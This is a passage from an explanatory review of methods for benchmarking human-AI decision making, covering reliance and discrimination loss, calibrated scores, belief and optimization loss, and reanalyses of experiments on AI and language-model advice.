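Labelling features by hand carries the same risk. In their 2025 paper on information value, Guo and colleagues replaced each video in a deepfake study with seven yes/no features, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The estimated benchmark leaves out anything else in the video that viewers could use.

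The benchmark for grouped signals may also be lower than what a team can achieve. The team that got 78 cases right would beat a benchmark of 76. Guo, Ustun and Hullman warn of this and recommend that participants see the grouped signals too. But they add that even showing a composite image of each group would not fully solve the problem if the AI's predictions still came from the original images, because those predictions could contain information that the composites lack.

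Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments, using the upper bound in the main text and grouped signals in an appendix, and report the same conclusions from both. This agreement is reassuring about the benchmark, which should lie between the two estimates apart from sampling error. It is less reassuring about the losses, because each loss is a difference between two quantities, at least one of which is biased, so both methods can give the same wrong answer. For example, the person who follows the AI in exactly half of the disagreements has no reliance loss, but both methods estimate a loss of 2 points, from 94 − 92 when every scan is treated as unique and from 76 − 74 when the machines are mixed.

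### Predicting the state with a model

A third method leaves it to a statistical model to work out which cases are alike. Guo and colleagues use it in the information-value paper. To estimate R(V), a researcher would:

1. train a model to predict the state from the signals;
2. use the model to get a probability for each state in each case;
3. choose the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities;
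4. score the action against the true state, and average over cases.

Their Algorithm 1 estimates the best achievable performance twice, once from a person's decisions alone and once with another signal added. The difference is the complementary information value of that signal.

The choice of model reintroduces both kinds of error. A simple model might add up the human's answer, the AI's answer and the kind of case, each with a fixed weight. In the example, such a model makes the same prediction for P and Q, because yes and no are equally common in both. It follows the AI whenever the two answers differ, and scores 76. To reach 84, it would have to weight the two answers differently for each kind of case. By contrast, a model that memorised every case would score 100 on the data it learned from.

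Testing on held-out cases removes the second error. On new cases, the model's choices follow a decision rule based on V, and no such rule can beat R(V) on average. A poor model can therefore make the estimate too low, but only chance can make it too high. The difference between two estimates, however, can be too high even on average. If the model for the smaller set of signals falls further short of its best achievable performance than the other model does, the added signal will look more valuable than it is.

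The model also needs to be calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days to which the model gives a 30% chance of rain. The simulated agent treats these probabilities as its beliefs and acts on them. With the umbrella payoffs from earlier, taking the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in three. If the model gives 30% on days when the true chance is 40%, the agent leaves the umbrella at home and loses 40 points on average, instead of the 30 it would lose by taking it. The estimated benchmark is then 10 points too low, even though the model may be good at ranking rainy days above dry ones.

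Guo and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of damage. The expected calibration error is the average distance between a predicted probability and the actual frequency among cases with that prediction. They show that correcting the agent's actions in hindsight, for instance by changing every "no umbrella" to "umbrella", could raise the estimated information value by at most

2 × (highest payoff − lowest payoff) × expected calibration error

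For the umbrella, this gives 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20 points, and the actual loss was 10. The guarantee doesn't cover information that the model's predictions don't capture. In the hundred cases, a model that always gives a 50% chance of yes is perfectly calibrated, but an agent who uses it earns only the no-signal baseline of 50.

To see how much the choice of model matters, Guo and colleagues used three models to estimate the value of chest X-rays for diagnosing heart problems. The payoff is 1 minus the squared error.

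| Model | Average payoff | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 77.5% | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.841 | 77.1% | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 78.9% | 0.036 | 0.076 |

The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest, so a study that relies on a single model could be quite inaccurate. Guo and colleagues conclude that calibration error is a better guide to the quality of an estimate than accuracy or average payoff, because gradient boosting has the lowest calibration error and the highest information value. The evidence for this is weak, since the neural network is better calibrated than linear regression but gives a lower estimate. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Information value is the benchmark minus the no-signal baseline, and that baseline doesn't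 depend on the model, so the neural network's higher average payoff should have given it the highest information value. Yet subtracting the last column from the first implies baselines ranging from 0.733 to 0.777. The theoretical guarantee doesn't resolve this either, because here it allows errors of 0.05 to 0.08, nearly as large as the estimates.

### Measuring uncertainty

Each of these methods gives a single number that would have been different with another sample. Guo and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate how much it would vary. They repeatedly draw a random sample from the recorded decisions and recalculate every quantity. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity gives its interval.

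A bootstrap interval accounts for sampling variation but not for bias in the estimation method. If every scan is unique, the agent appears to know the outcomes in every resample too. In the example, the interval would run from roughly 89 to 99 and exclude the true benchmark of 84.

The pseudocode in the 2024 paper resamples individual decisions, but decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so resampling whole participants would usually give an interval that better reflects the uncertainty. With a predictive model, the researcher should also separate training and test cases before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same case can end up in both sets, and the model is then tested on cases it was trained on.

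### Information that only the person saw

If the recorded features of a case omit something the person noticed, the estimated benchmark is too low unless it also uses the person's recorded decisions as a proxy for the missing information. To check whether the decisions are needed, Guo, Ustun and Hullman compare the benchmark for the features alone with the benchmark for the features plus the decisions. If adding the decisions raises the benchmark, they use the higher figure as the best achievable performance.

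This comparison can miss private information. Suppose the file in the example contains only the AI's recommendation, while the person can also see which machine made the scan. An agent who knows only the AI's recommendation scores 76. An agent who also knows the person's recommendation still scores 76, because the AI is right more often than the person when they disagree. The person therefore seems to know nothing extra.

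Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a more sensitive test that does not require a benchmark. They pair cases with nearly identical recorded features and swap the two human decisions in each pair with probability one half. They repeat this many times and compare the error of the real decisions with that of the shuffled ones. If people used only the recorded features, plus some random noise, swapping should make no systematic difference to the error. If the real decisions have a lower error than almost all the shuffled versions, people probably knew something that wasn't recorded. Using more pairs makes the test more powerful, but the matches get worse, which raises the risk of a false positive.

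Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score based on nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions reflected useful information missing from those inputs. Comparing accuracy alone might have led the hospital to automate the decision and lose that information.

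*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers by checking whether their actions are linked to students' later outcomes after accounting for administrative data. Such a link is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers target their actions expertly. Unlike a prediction, advice can change the outcome, so a link may also mean that the advice worked.

Detecting private information is easier than measuring its full value. In the example, when the AI recommends yes, the true answer is yes in 90% of cases where the human agrees and 55% where the human does not. With enough data, the swapping test would detect this difference. But disagreements are equally common for scans from either machine, so the recommendations don't reveal which machine made the scan. The benchmark would stay at 76, but someone who can see the machine could reach 84.

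In general, a decision reveals only the information the person used, and only in the form they used it. Alur and colleagues imagine an expert who sees an important quantity exactly but reacts only to whether it is positive or negative. A researcher can't learn the quantity's size from the expert's decisions, and could learn nothing about the quantity if the expert had ignored it. In both cases, the researcher mistakes information the expert didn't use for information the expert never had. Asking for probabilities instead of yes/no answers helps a little, because it records more of what the person believed.

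### What a study has to collect

For each decision, researchers need to record the features of the case, the person's answer before seeing advice, the AI's recommendation, any explanation shown, the final answer and the true state. They also need to record who made the decision, so that they can fix the reliance level separately for each participant. Guo and colleagues' imagined re-arrest experiment would produce 4,000 such records.

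Other people's answers to the same cases are a poor substitute for the decision-maker's own answer before advice, because they don't show what that person noticed. The best-single-agent baseline and the benchmark can be calculated without final answers, so a researcher can run a pilot without advice to check whether there is any room for complementary performance before running the full experiment.

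The true state can be hard to get. If doctors perform biopsies only on patients they suspect are ill, nobody learns the state of the others. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this problem in one example by giving every decision not to do a biopsy the same fixed payoff, whatever the patient's condition. This makes the calculation possible, but it means that missing a cancer has the same payoff as sparing a healthy patient the procedure.

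Complete records still don't justify the conclusion that people decided badly. To make sure that participants could have found the best response themselves, Hullman and colleagues ask researchers to:

- explain the possible states, the possible actions and the scoring;
- give participants the prior probabilities and enough about the signals to work out the probability of each state, unless the display already shows it;
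- use the same scoring rule for payment and analysis, or elicit beliefs with a proper scoring rule;
- compare the results with the best attainable score, and allow for learning if participants get feedback.

In a hypothetical study described by Hullman and colleagues, participants decide whether to book flights using a model that predicts delays. They know the model is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction. But they don't know how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure takes account of which answer the model gave. If explanations lead more people to follow wrong advice, the researchers running the study might report over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues would reject that conclusion, because even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out when to follow the model.

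Problems like this were common in the surveyed research. Of the 39 studies that drew conclusions about flawed decisions, 7 gave participants enough information in every condition and 3 did so in some conditions. Another 25 never did, and 4 reported too little to tell. Only 7 used the same scoring rule for payment and analysis throughout, and 14 paid a flat fee. Some told participants how accurate the AI was on one set of cases, then showed them cases where its accuracy was different. The studies appeared between 2018 and 2021, so practice may have improved since.

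Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways participants can lose payoff in a study that meets the standard: starting from the wrong prior, misreading the display, updating incorrectly, and choosing the wrong action for their beliefs. Separating these losses usually requires extra questions during the experiment, such as asking participants for their beliefs as well as their decisions.

Outside the laboratory, people may have no way to learn the joint distribution. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to forecast the results of a hundred experiments in minutes, but must run the experiments to find out how good the forecasts are. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person in this position who wants a rule that does at least as well as ignoring the AI under every plausible distribution and better under at least one.

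If the person knew the distribution, the AI would be useful whenever its forecast added anything to their own. Without that knowledge the requirement is stricter. For numerical forecasts with normally distributed errors, scored by squared error, a rule that gives some positive weight to the AI and always improves on ignoring it exists only if

c < m × n

Here c is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, m is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and n is the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is noise. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, c is zero or negative, and using the AI is safe as long as its forecast has some minimum covariance with the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, for using it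 to be safe.

Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model errors on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found them positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. On tasks like these, a cautious person could reasonably give the AI little weight and still fall well short of R(V), because the researcher calculated R(V) with outcomes the person had never seen.

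## Three advice experiments reanalysed

In 2024, Guo and colleagues calculated the benchmark and the two losses for three published experiments, on fake hotel reviews, law-school admission questions and re-arrest. The data are historical, and the AI advisers were all far weaker than current systems. They were a linear text classifier, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa (a small language model from 2019) and a logistic regression. Guo and colleagues plot the losses but give no numbers, describing them only as larger or smaller.

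### Hotel reviews: an AI far better than its users

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other workers had written the fakes. A classifier trained on 1,280 of the reviews correctly labelled about 87% of the remaining 320. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

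| What participants saw | Accuracy | Points below the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | 35.9 |
| AI's answer | 61.9% | 25.1 |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 17.3 |
| AI's answer and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% | 14.5 |
| AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy | 74.6% | 12.4 |

Lai and Tan concluded that people improve substantially only when they see the AI's answer, and that adding an explanation helps about as much as stating the AI's accuracy. They also saw a trade-off, because the conditions with the highest accuracy gave people the least independence.

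Guo and colleagues add that the benchmark is only slightly above the AI's own score, so a team could gain little over the AI alone. A rough calculation shows why. If the human's errors and the AI's were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 6% of the reviews, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score about 94%. But the AI would be right in more than 86% of disagreements. To beat it, people would have to identify the few disagreements in which they were right, even though their own answers were barely more accurate than chance. Guo and colleagues therefore consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance. That isn't really a criticism of Lai and Tan, who wanted to know how far assistance could raise human accuracy.

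The split also separates two conditions with similar accuracy. Reliance loss was about the same with the heatmap as with the accuracy statement, but discrimination loss was lower with the statement. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the AI's accuracy helped people tell when to follow it. This is a little odd, since the same 87% appeared with every review and so could not show which predictions were wrong. But Lai and Tan found that participants who saw the statement followed correct predictions significantly more often than incorrect ones, while those who saw the heatmap did not. The two groups differ by only 2.1 points in accuracy, so the contrast does not support strong conclusions.

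### LSAT questions: a team that beat both its members

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that most earlier studies had used an AI much better than its users, so they chose questions on which the two were about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of the experiment that used 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI got 65% of these right, and people in a pilot study got 67%.

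Each condition had about 100 participants. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Three of those four also saw explanations: for the AI's top answer, for its top two answers, or for the top two only when its confidence was low. No software at the time could generate reasonable explanations for such questions, so one of the researchers wrote them with the help of a test-preparation book. They included plausible arguments for wrong answers.

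All four assisted groups did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 20.1% relative to unaided people, and adding explanations of any type did not significantly improve on that. Explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues worried that explanations had increased blind trust.

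Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI too often in every condition. But an ideal agent who followed it equally often would have scored almost as high as the benchmark, so over-reliance lowered scores only slightly. Most of the gap between participants and the benchmark was discrimination loss, and none of the explanations significantly reduced either this or the reliance loss. If this is right, persuading people to trust the AI less would have done little to improve their scores. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise when the AI tends to be right, rather than explanations of how it reached its answer.

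The task itself partly explains the small reliance loss. With four options, the human and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, in which case it doesn't matter which one the agent follows. If their errors are unrelated and all wrong answers are equally tempting, an agent who knows which answer is correct loses nothing at any reliance level between about 41% and 55%.

The benchmark is also a problem. The answer to a logic question follows from its text, so an ideal agent who sees the text and knows the joint distribution knows the answer. The benchmark is then the share of questions that at least one of the person and the AI gets right, or about 88% if their errors are unrelated. The gap between observed performance and 88% therefore includes every failure to solve a question. Someone who can't work out the answer has little to go on except the AI's confidence and their own, so it seems harsh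 to say they failed to discriminate between good and bad advice when it would be just as accurate to say they found the question hard.

### Re-arrest predictions: answering before seeing the advice

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) tested whether people make different predictions when they see the AI's prediction straight away. Berger and colleagues, who reused the data, report that 531 laypeople each judged 40 offender profiles from Pennsylvania. Participants learned the true outcome for the first 14 profiles and received the AI's prediction for the other 26. One group saw the prediction with the profile, while the other answered first, then saw the prediction and could revise. The AI was right on 67% of the cases that Berger and colleagues selected.

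According to Guo and colleagues, the original analysis found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or error rates, but their own analysis found the trade-off mentioned earlier. People who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, both when they gave probabilities and when they answered yes or no.

The evidence for this is shaky. When Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with grouped signals in an appendix, they credit the improvement in reliance loss to the other group, which saw the advice straight away. Yet they introduce the appendix by saying that all their conclusions hold. Either the wording is a mistake or the result reversed. The result of the experiment on everyday images that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed matches the one in Guo and colleagues' main text.

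Guo and colleagues also report that people were better at giving probabilities than at answering yes or no, but this comparison is misleading because they scored both kinds of answer as 1 minus the squared error. A yes/no answer scores 1 or 0, so an AI that is right 67% of the time averages 0.67, while a person who knows nothing and reports 50% for every defendant gets 0.75. Comparisons within each task are safer. In those, Guo and colleagues found that advised people beat unaided ones when giving probabilities but not when answering yes or no.

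### Is following the AI in the wrong cases the main problem?

The claim that discrimination loss matters most rests mainly on the LSAT data. The main plots use the upper bound, which can count chance errors as poor judgement. With grouped signals, Guo and colleagues still find a modest reliance loss and a large discrimination loss on the LSAT questions. This is good evidence for the claim because grouping usually lowers the benchmark, which leaves less room for discrimination loss. For the hotel reviews, the benchmark also stays only slightly above the AI's score.

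A more serious problem is that the advised participants in the hotel and LSAT experiments never answered before seeing the advice, so the only unaided answers came from other people. Guo and colleagues treat the human recommendation as a draw from the distribution of human answers to the same question, so it can differ from what the advised person would have answered alone.

Using another person's answers as the human recommendations can move losses between the reliance and discrimination categories. Suppose an AI is right about 87 of 100 hotel reviews, and a participant ignores it and guesses, scoring 50. The whole 37-point shortfall is reliance loss, because the participant never follows the AI. But suppose the researcher has to use another guesser's answers as the human recommendations. These differ from the AI's answers on 50 reviews, and the participant happens to agree with the AI on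 25 of those, so the measured reliance level is 50% instead of zero. An ideal agent with that reliance level and no way to tell the reviews apart would score 68.5. The researcher would therefore report 18.5 points of reliance loss and 18.5 of discrimination loss, although the participant made no attempt to discriminate.

More generally, if people keep their own answer whenever it matches the AI's,

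measured reliance level = q + (1 − q) × g

Here q is the share of measured disagreements in which the person's own, unrecorded answer already matched the AI's. In the remaining disagreements, g is how often the person switches from a different answer to the AI's. The measured level is never below g and is usually above it, so some of the over-reliance on the LSAT questions may be an artefact.

Data from other tasks suggest that which problem is larger depends on how the human and the AI compare. Berger and colleagues conclude that people judging the hotel reviews could have done much better just by accepting more advice, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. For the book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, they conclude that only a large improvement in that ability would have helped much.

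Berger and colleagues also compare AI advice with a procedure in which the AI and a person answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. This procedure did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They attribute its advantage to people's poor discrimination between correct and incorrect advice, but their averages point elsewhere:

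| When the first person and the AI disagree | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person who receives the AI's advice | 34% | 20% |
| Second person who breaks the tie | 71% | 53% |

Signal detection theory measures discrimination by d′, the distance between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve. It is nearly the same for the advised person (0.43) and the tie-breaker (0.48). On these averages, almost all of the advantage comes from siding with the AI more often. Averages over ten datasets can hide differences between them, but these give little reason to think that improving discrimination should always come first. The case for improving it first is strongest when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, as on the LSAT questions.

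### Advice from language models

No published study seems to have applied the split to advice from a language model, perhaps partly because of the form that advice takes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the usual measures of reliance to experiments in which a judge receives advice and decides what to do with it, and notes that the AI in such studies typically predicts a single label. A long conversation or a draft report may contain no single recommendation to adopt or reject, which leaves no clear way to count disagreements.

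Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. The closest study, *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answers. Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. The models' answers were correct in 65.0% of the trials, so people would again have done better by always copying the AI.

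The results for four of the models show how much the advice varied in quality. The last two columns give the share of all trials in which participants made that change.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |

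These figures allow a rough split of the shortfall into reliance loss and discrimination loss. If the participants who read Gemini's analyses started at the overall average of 45.7%, they finished at about 66%, some 28 points below the model alone. They changed 30.0% of their answers, so they can't have adopted the model's answer in more than 30% of trials. An ideal agent with the same limit would have reached at most 76%. At least 17 points of the shortfall are therefore reliance loss, and at most 10 are discrimination loss. For GPT-5.1, whose readers changed 37.8% of their answers, the same calculation gives at least 3 points of reliance loss and at most 15 of discrimination loss, so either could be larger.

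The Gemini result resembles the hotel reviews more than the LSAT questions, because the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Across all eight models, participants who were wrong at first ended up with the correct answer in only 36.4% of cases where the model was right. Those who were right at first kept their answer in 89.7% of cases where the model was wrong. Both rates are similar to those in Berger and colleagues' older datasets, so people seem about as reluctant to give up their own answers for a language model's as they were for a simpler system's. Newer models are more accurate than these eight, so the same reluctance would make people miss more correct answers.

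Cheng and colleagues also define a rational benchmark, but they attribute the whole gap below it to *rhetorical misalignment*, meaning that the model presented its information in a way that led people to a worse decision. Under this definition, a loss counts as rhetorical misalignment even when somebody ignores a clear and correct message. But when participants who changed their minds explained why in writing, 58.9% of the coded cases involved deferring to the AI because they considered it a reliable or expert source. Such deference can be a mistake in a particular case even if people defer too rarely overall.

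Language models can also write the explanations that Bansal and colleagues had to write by hand. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares several kinds of support on an LSAT task where the AI alone was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5% right, those who also had explanations from experts got 55.5%, and those with explanations from a language model got 72.5%. This last group agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, both the highest of any group. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explaining the top answer helped when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong. The results probably differ because a good explanation of a logic question helps people solve it, and someone who has solved it no longer needs to guess whether the AI is right.

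## Information missing from final decisions, and information badly used

Reliance loss and discrimination loss require a recommendation that the person either adopts or rejects, and a long conversation with a language model may not contain one. Wu and colleagues proposed a different split in their 2023 paper on charts. To use it, a researcher who has estimated the rational benchmark needs only the final decisions and the true states. The split doesn't require an AI or an answer recorded before advice.

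### The calibrated score

Suppose a rational agent sees a person's final decision and nothing else about the case. It knows how often each state occurs when the person makes that decision, and it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, which may differ from the person's own. Its average payoff is the *calibrated score*. This is the rational benchmark with the decision b as the only signal:

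R(b) = E[S(a(b), θ)], where a(b) is the action that maximises E[S(a, θ) | b]

The calibrated score is never below observed performance B, because the agent can leave every decision as it is. It is never above R(V) either, provided V includes everything the person used, because the decisions then contain no information about the state that V lacks. It therefore divides the gap between R(V) and B into two losses, neither of which can be negative:

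Belief loss = (R(V) − R(b)) / Δ

Optimization loss = (R(b) − B) / Δ

Belief loss comes from differences between cases that the decisions don't reflect. Optimization loss comes from information that the decisions do reflect but the person used badly. Here Δ is R(V) − R(∅), the full value of the signals. Guo and colleagues measure their Δ from the best-single-agent baseline, so percentages from the two splits are not comparable.

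For example, suppose yes and no are equally common and the payoff is 1 minus the squared error. A person always reports 90% for the answer they favour, and is right 70% of the time whether they favour yes or no. Their average payoff is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75. An agent who sees only these reports would change each 90% to 70% and score 0.79. If the signals support one answer with 80% probability in every case, the benchmark is 0.84. Before dividing by Δ, the optimization loss is 0.79 − 0.75 = 0.04 and the belief loss is 0.84 − 0.79 = 0.05.

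The belief loss arises because the person favours the less likely answer in one case out of six. The agent can't correct this because a report of 90% looks the same whether or not the signals support it.

Someone who reports 50% every time would also score 0.75, so that score alone gives no evidence that the person here looked at the cases. Their calibrated score of 0.79 shows that their reports contained information.

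When a study compares several displays, Wu and colleagues also calculate the information loss of each. In their road-salting example, the chart that shows only the expected temperature has an information loss of 100%, or 2.27 points per day.

Someone who salts every day, whichever chart they see, loses 9.20 points per day. An agent who sees only these identical decisions would never salt and would lose 7.96, so the optimization loss is 1.24 points with either chart. The other 2.27 points are information loss if the chart showed only the expected temperature, and belief loss if it showed the uncertainty.

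### Choosing when to leave for the bus

Wu and colleagues applied the split to an experiment by Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) in which people decided when to leave for a bus stop. Participants saw a prediction of the bus's arrival time, as a chart or as text, and chose a minute between 0 and 30. They gained points for time spent on other activities before reaching the stop and for time at their destination, and lost points for waiting. The point rates differed across three scenarios.

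Fernandes and colleagues reported that with one of their best charts, about 80% of decisions would earn at least 90% of the optimal payoff. But choosing the same minute every time, if it is the best fixed choice, earns an average of 90% to 96% of the optimal payoff, depending on the scenario. The share of the gap between that average and the optimum that people closed is a more informative measure.

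By that standard they did poorly, as many groups scored only a little above the no-signal baseline. Yet their decisions contained much of the available information. With one exception, the calibrated score captured over 80% of the value of the signals in one scenario, over 65% in another and over 61% in the third. In the third scenario, people who saw an interval scored slightly below the baseline, so their optimization loss must have been over 61% of the value of the signals. A consistent habit, such as always leaving a few minutes too late, could produce this pattern. The pattern suggests that people needed help choosing a time more than they needed a clearer chart.

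The exception was a group who saw only the mean arrival time. Their decisions captured 47% in the second scenario. Unlike in the road-salting example, this display has no information loss, because every prediction in the experiment had a different mean and a rational agent could work out the rest of the prediction from it. We could hardly expect real people to do that, so it seems a little unfair to count all of the missing 53% against them.

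Optimization loss can be unfair in a similar way. Many experiments don't tell participants the prior probabilities, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that any resulting loss counts as optimization loss.

### Why yes/no decisions show only belief loss

In the hundred cases, the person who follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements gets 75 right. This person's yes answers are correct 75% of the time, and so are the no answers. An agent who sees only the person's answer would therefore repeat it and also score 75. So the optimization loss is zero, and all 9 recoverable points are belief loss.

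Wu and colleagues point out that in a task with two possible actions, optimization loss can appear only if the person does no better than the no-signal baseline, like the person who salts every day. The agent can do only four things with a yes/no answer: keep it, reverse it, always say yes or always say no. Always saying the same thing earns at most the baseline. Keeping and reversing together earn exactly as much as always yes and always no together, because each pair covers both actions once in every case. So if keeping the answers earns more than the baseline, reversing them must earn less than the baseline, and the agent can do no better than keep them.

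A yes/no answer reveals very little about what the person believed. Suppose someone follows the AI in every disagreement and gets 76 right. A researcher also asks how confident they are in each answer. They report 90% when they agree with the AI, 80% when they disagree about a scan from the new machine, and 60% when they disagree about one from the old machine. In these old-machine disagreements, the AI is right only 30% of the time. An agent who sees the confidence reports would reverse every answer given with 60% confidence and get 84 right. The 8-point difference counts as optimization loss, but it would all count as belief loss if the researcher had only the yes/no answers.

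| Person and what the researcher records | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Belief loss | Optimization loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI in 30 of 40 disagreements; yes/no answers | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in all 40; yes/no answers | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in all 40; answers with confidence | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Wu and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021), with a similar result. Participants in a fantasy sports game saw charts of their team's predicted scores with and without a new player, and decided whether to pay for the player. They also estimated the probability that the team would score higher with the player. Their decisions beat the no-signal baseline, so the optimization loss was zero. The decisions implied by their probability estimates scored worse than their real decisions, but recalibrating the estimates raised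 that score considerably.

Kale and colleagues suggested that people did worse on the estimates because nobody paid them for accuracy, or because people perceive a probability differently from how they weigh it in a decision. Wu and colleagues argue that participants had extracted much of the information but struggled to report it. The payoff depended on the chance of winning, which was easier to read from the charts than the probability participants were asked to estimate. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't settle it because the two tasks differed in both the question and the payment.

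### What each split can answer

Reliance loss and discrimination loss concern whose answer a person should have adopted, and in which cases. They can help someone decide whether to change how much people rely on an AI. Belief loss and optimization loss concern how much of the available information remains in the decisions, which can help someone choose between improving the display and correcting people's answers. For the person who scores 75, the split between belief loss and optimization loss shows only that a correction would have to use something besides the yes/no answer to help.

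This person may have noticed which machine made the scan but drawn the wrong conclusion, and in that case the name "belief loss" is misleading. The calculation tests whether an error is consistent enough to undo. If someone reads every 60% on a chart as 80%, an agent who sees their reports can correct them, so the error counts as optimization loss even though the person misread the chart. But if someone reads 60% and 90% correctly and then treats them alike, the error counts as belief loss.

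Hullman and colleagues use "optimization loss" for choosing the wrong action given one's beliefs. Wu and colleagues also use it for failures to update beliefs properly.

When a study records probabilities instead of yes/no answers, nearly every report can be unique. The agent can then match each report to its outcome, which makes the calibrated score too high for the same reason that the upper bound on the benchmark is too high. Wu and colleagues therefore grouped the probabilities in the fantasy sports study into intervals of 0.02.

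Pooling people also affects how the loss is divided, because the same reported confidence may reflect different accuracy in different people. Suppose two people always report 90%, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. An agent who knows who made each report scores 0.80 on average under the squared-error payoff. An agent who doesn't know has to treat every report as 70% and scores 0.79. Pooling therefore counts 0.01 of optimization loss as belief loss.

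The calibrated score also has a use beyond splitting losses: Guo and colleagues likewise treat decisions as signals in order to value further information.

### The older split into calibration and refinement

Weather forecasters had a closely related calculation decades earlier. Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), divides the average squared error of probability forecasts, known as the Brier score, into three terms:

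squared error = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the error from always forecasting the event's overall frequency. Resolution measures how far the event's frequency after each forecast differs from its overall frequency. Reliability, despite its name, penalizes forecasts that differ from the frequencies that follow them. For the person who always reports 90%, uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.25.

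*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives resolution and reliability as differences between the average scores of the original forecasts, recalibrated forecasts and a constant reference forecast. Reliability is therefore the optimization loss before division by Δ, and resolution is the calibrated score minus the no-signal baseline.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove that the score under any proper scoring rule is the sum of a calibration component and a refinement component. The calibration component is zero for a calibrated forecaster, and under a strictly proper rule it is negative for any other. They imagine an observer who has no weather data but knows how often it rains after each forecast. If the observer replaces each forecast with that frequency, the calibration component rises to zero and the refinement component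 doesn't change. The agent behind the calibrated score does the same thing, so the refinement component is the calibrated score for probability reports.

DeGroot and Fienberg also note that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. A low optimization loss is therefore poor evidence of skill. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, argue that calibration should not be used to identify expertise at all, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. They look for expertise in refinement instead.

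Refinement alone doesn't show whether a forecaster missed available information or had none to use. In the example, the recalibrated reports still have a squared error of 0.21, and separating its causes requires the benchmark. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, do this for machine-learning models. With S for the reported probability of yes, C for the actual frequency of yes given that report, Q for the probability given all the features, and Y for the outcome (1 or 0), the formula is

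E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

In the example this is 0.25 = 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.16, where the terms on the right are the optimization loss, the belief loss and the information loss relative to the state itself. (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the belief loss "information loss".) Recalibration can reduce only the optimization loss. Reducing the belief loss requires reports that retain more of the information in the features, and reducing the information loss requires richer features or better data.

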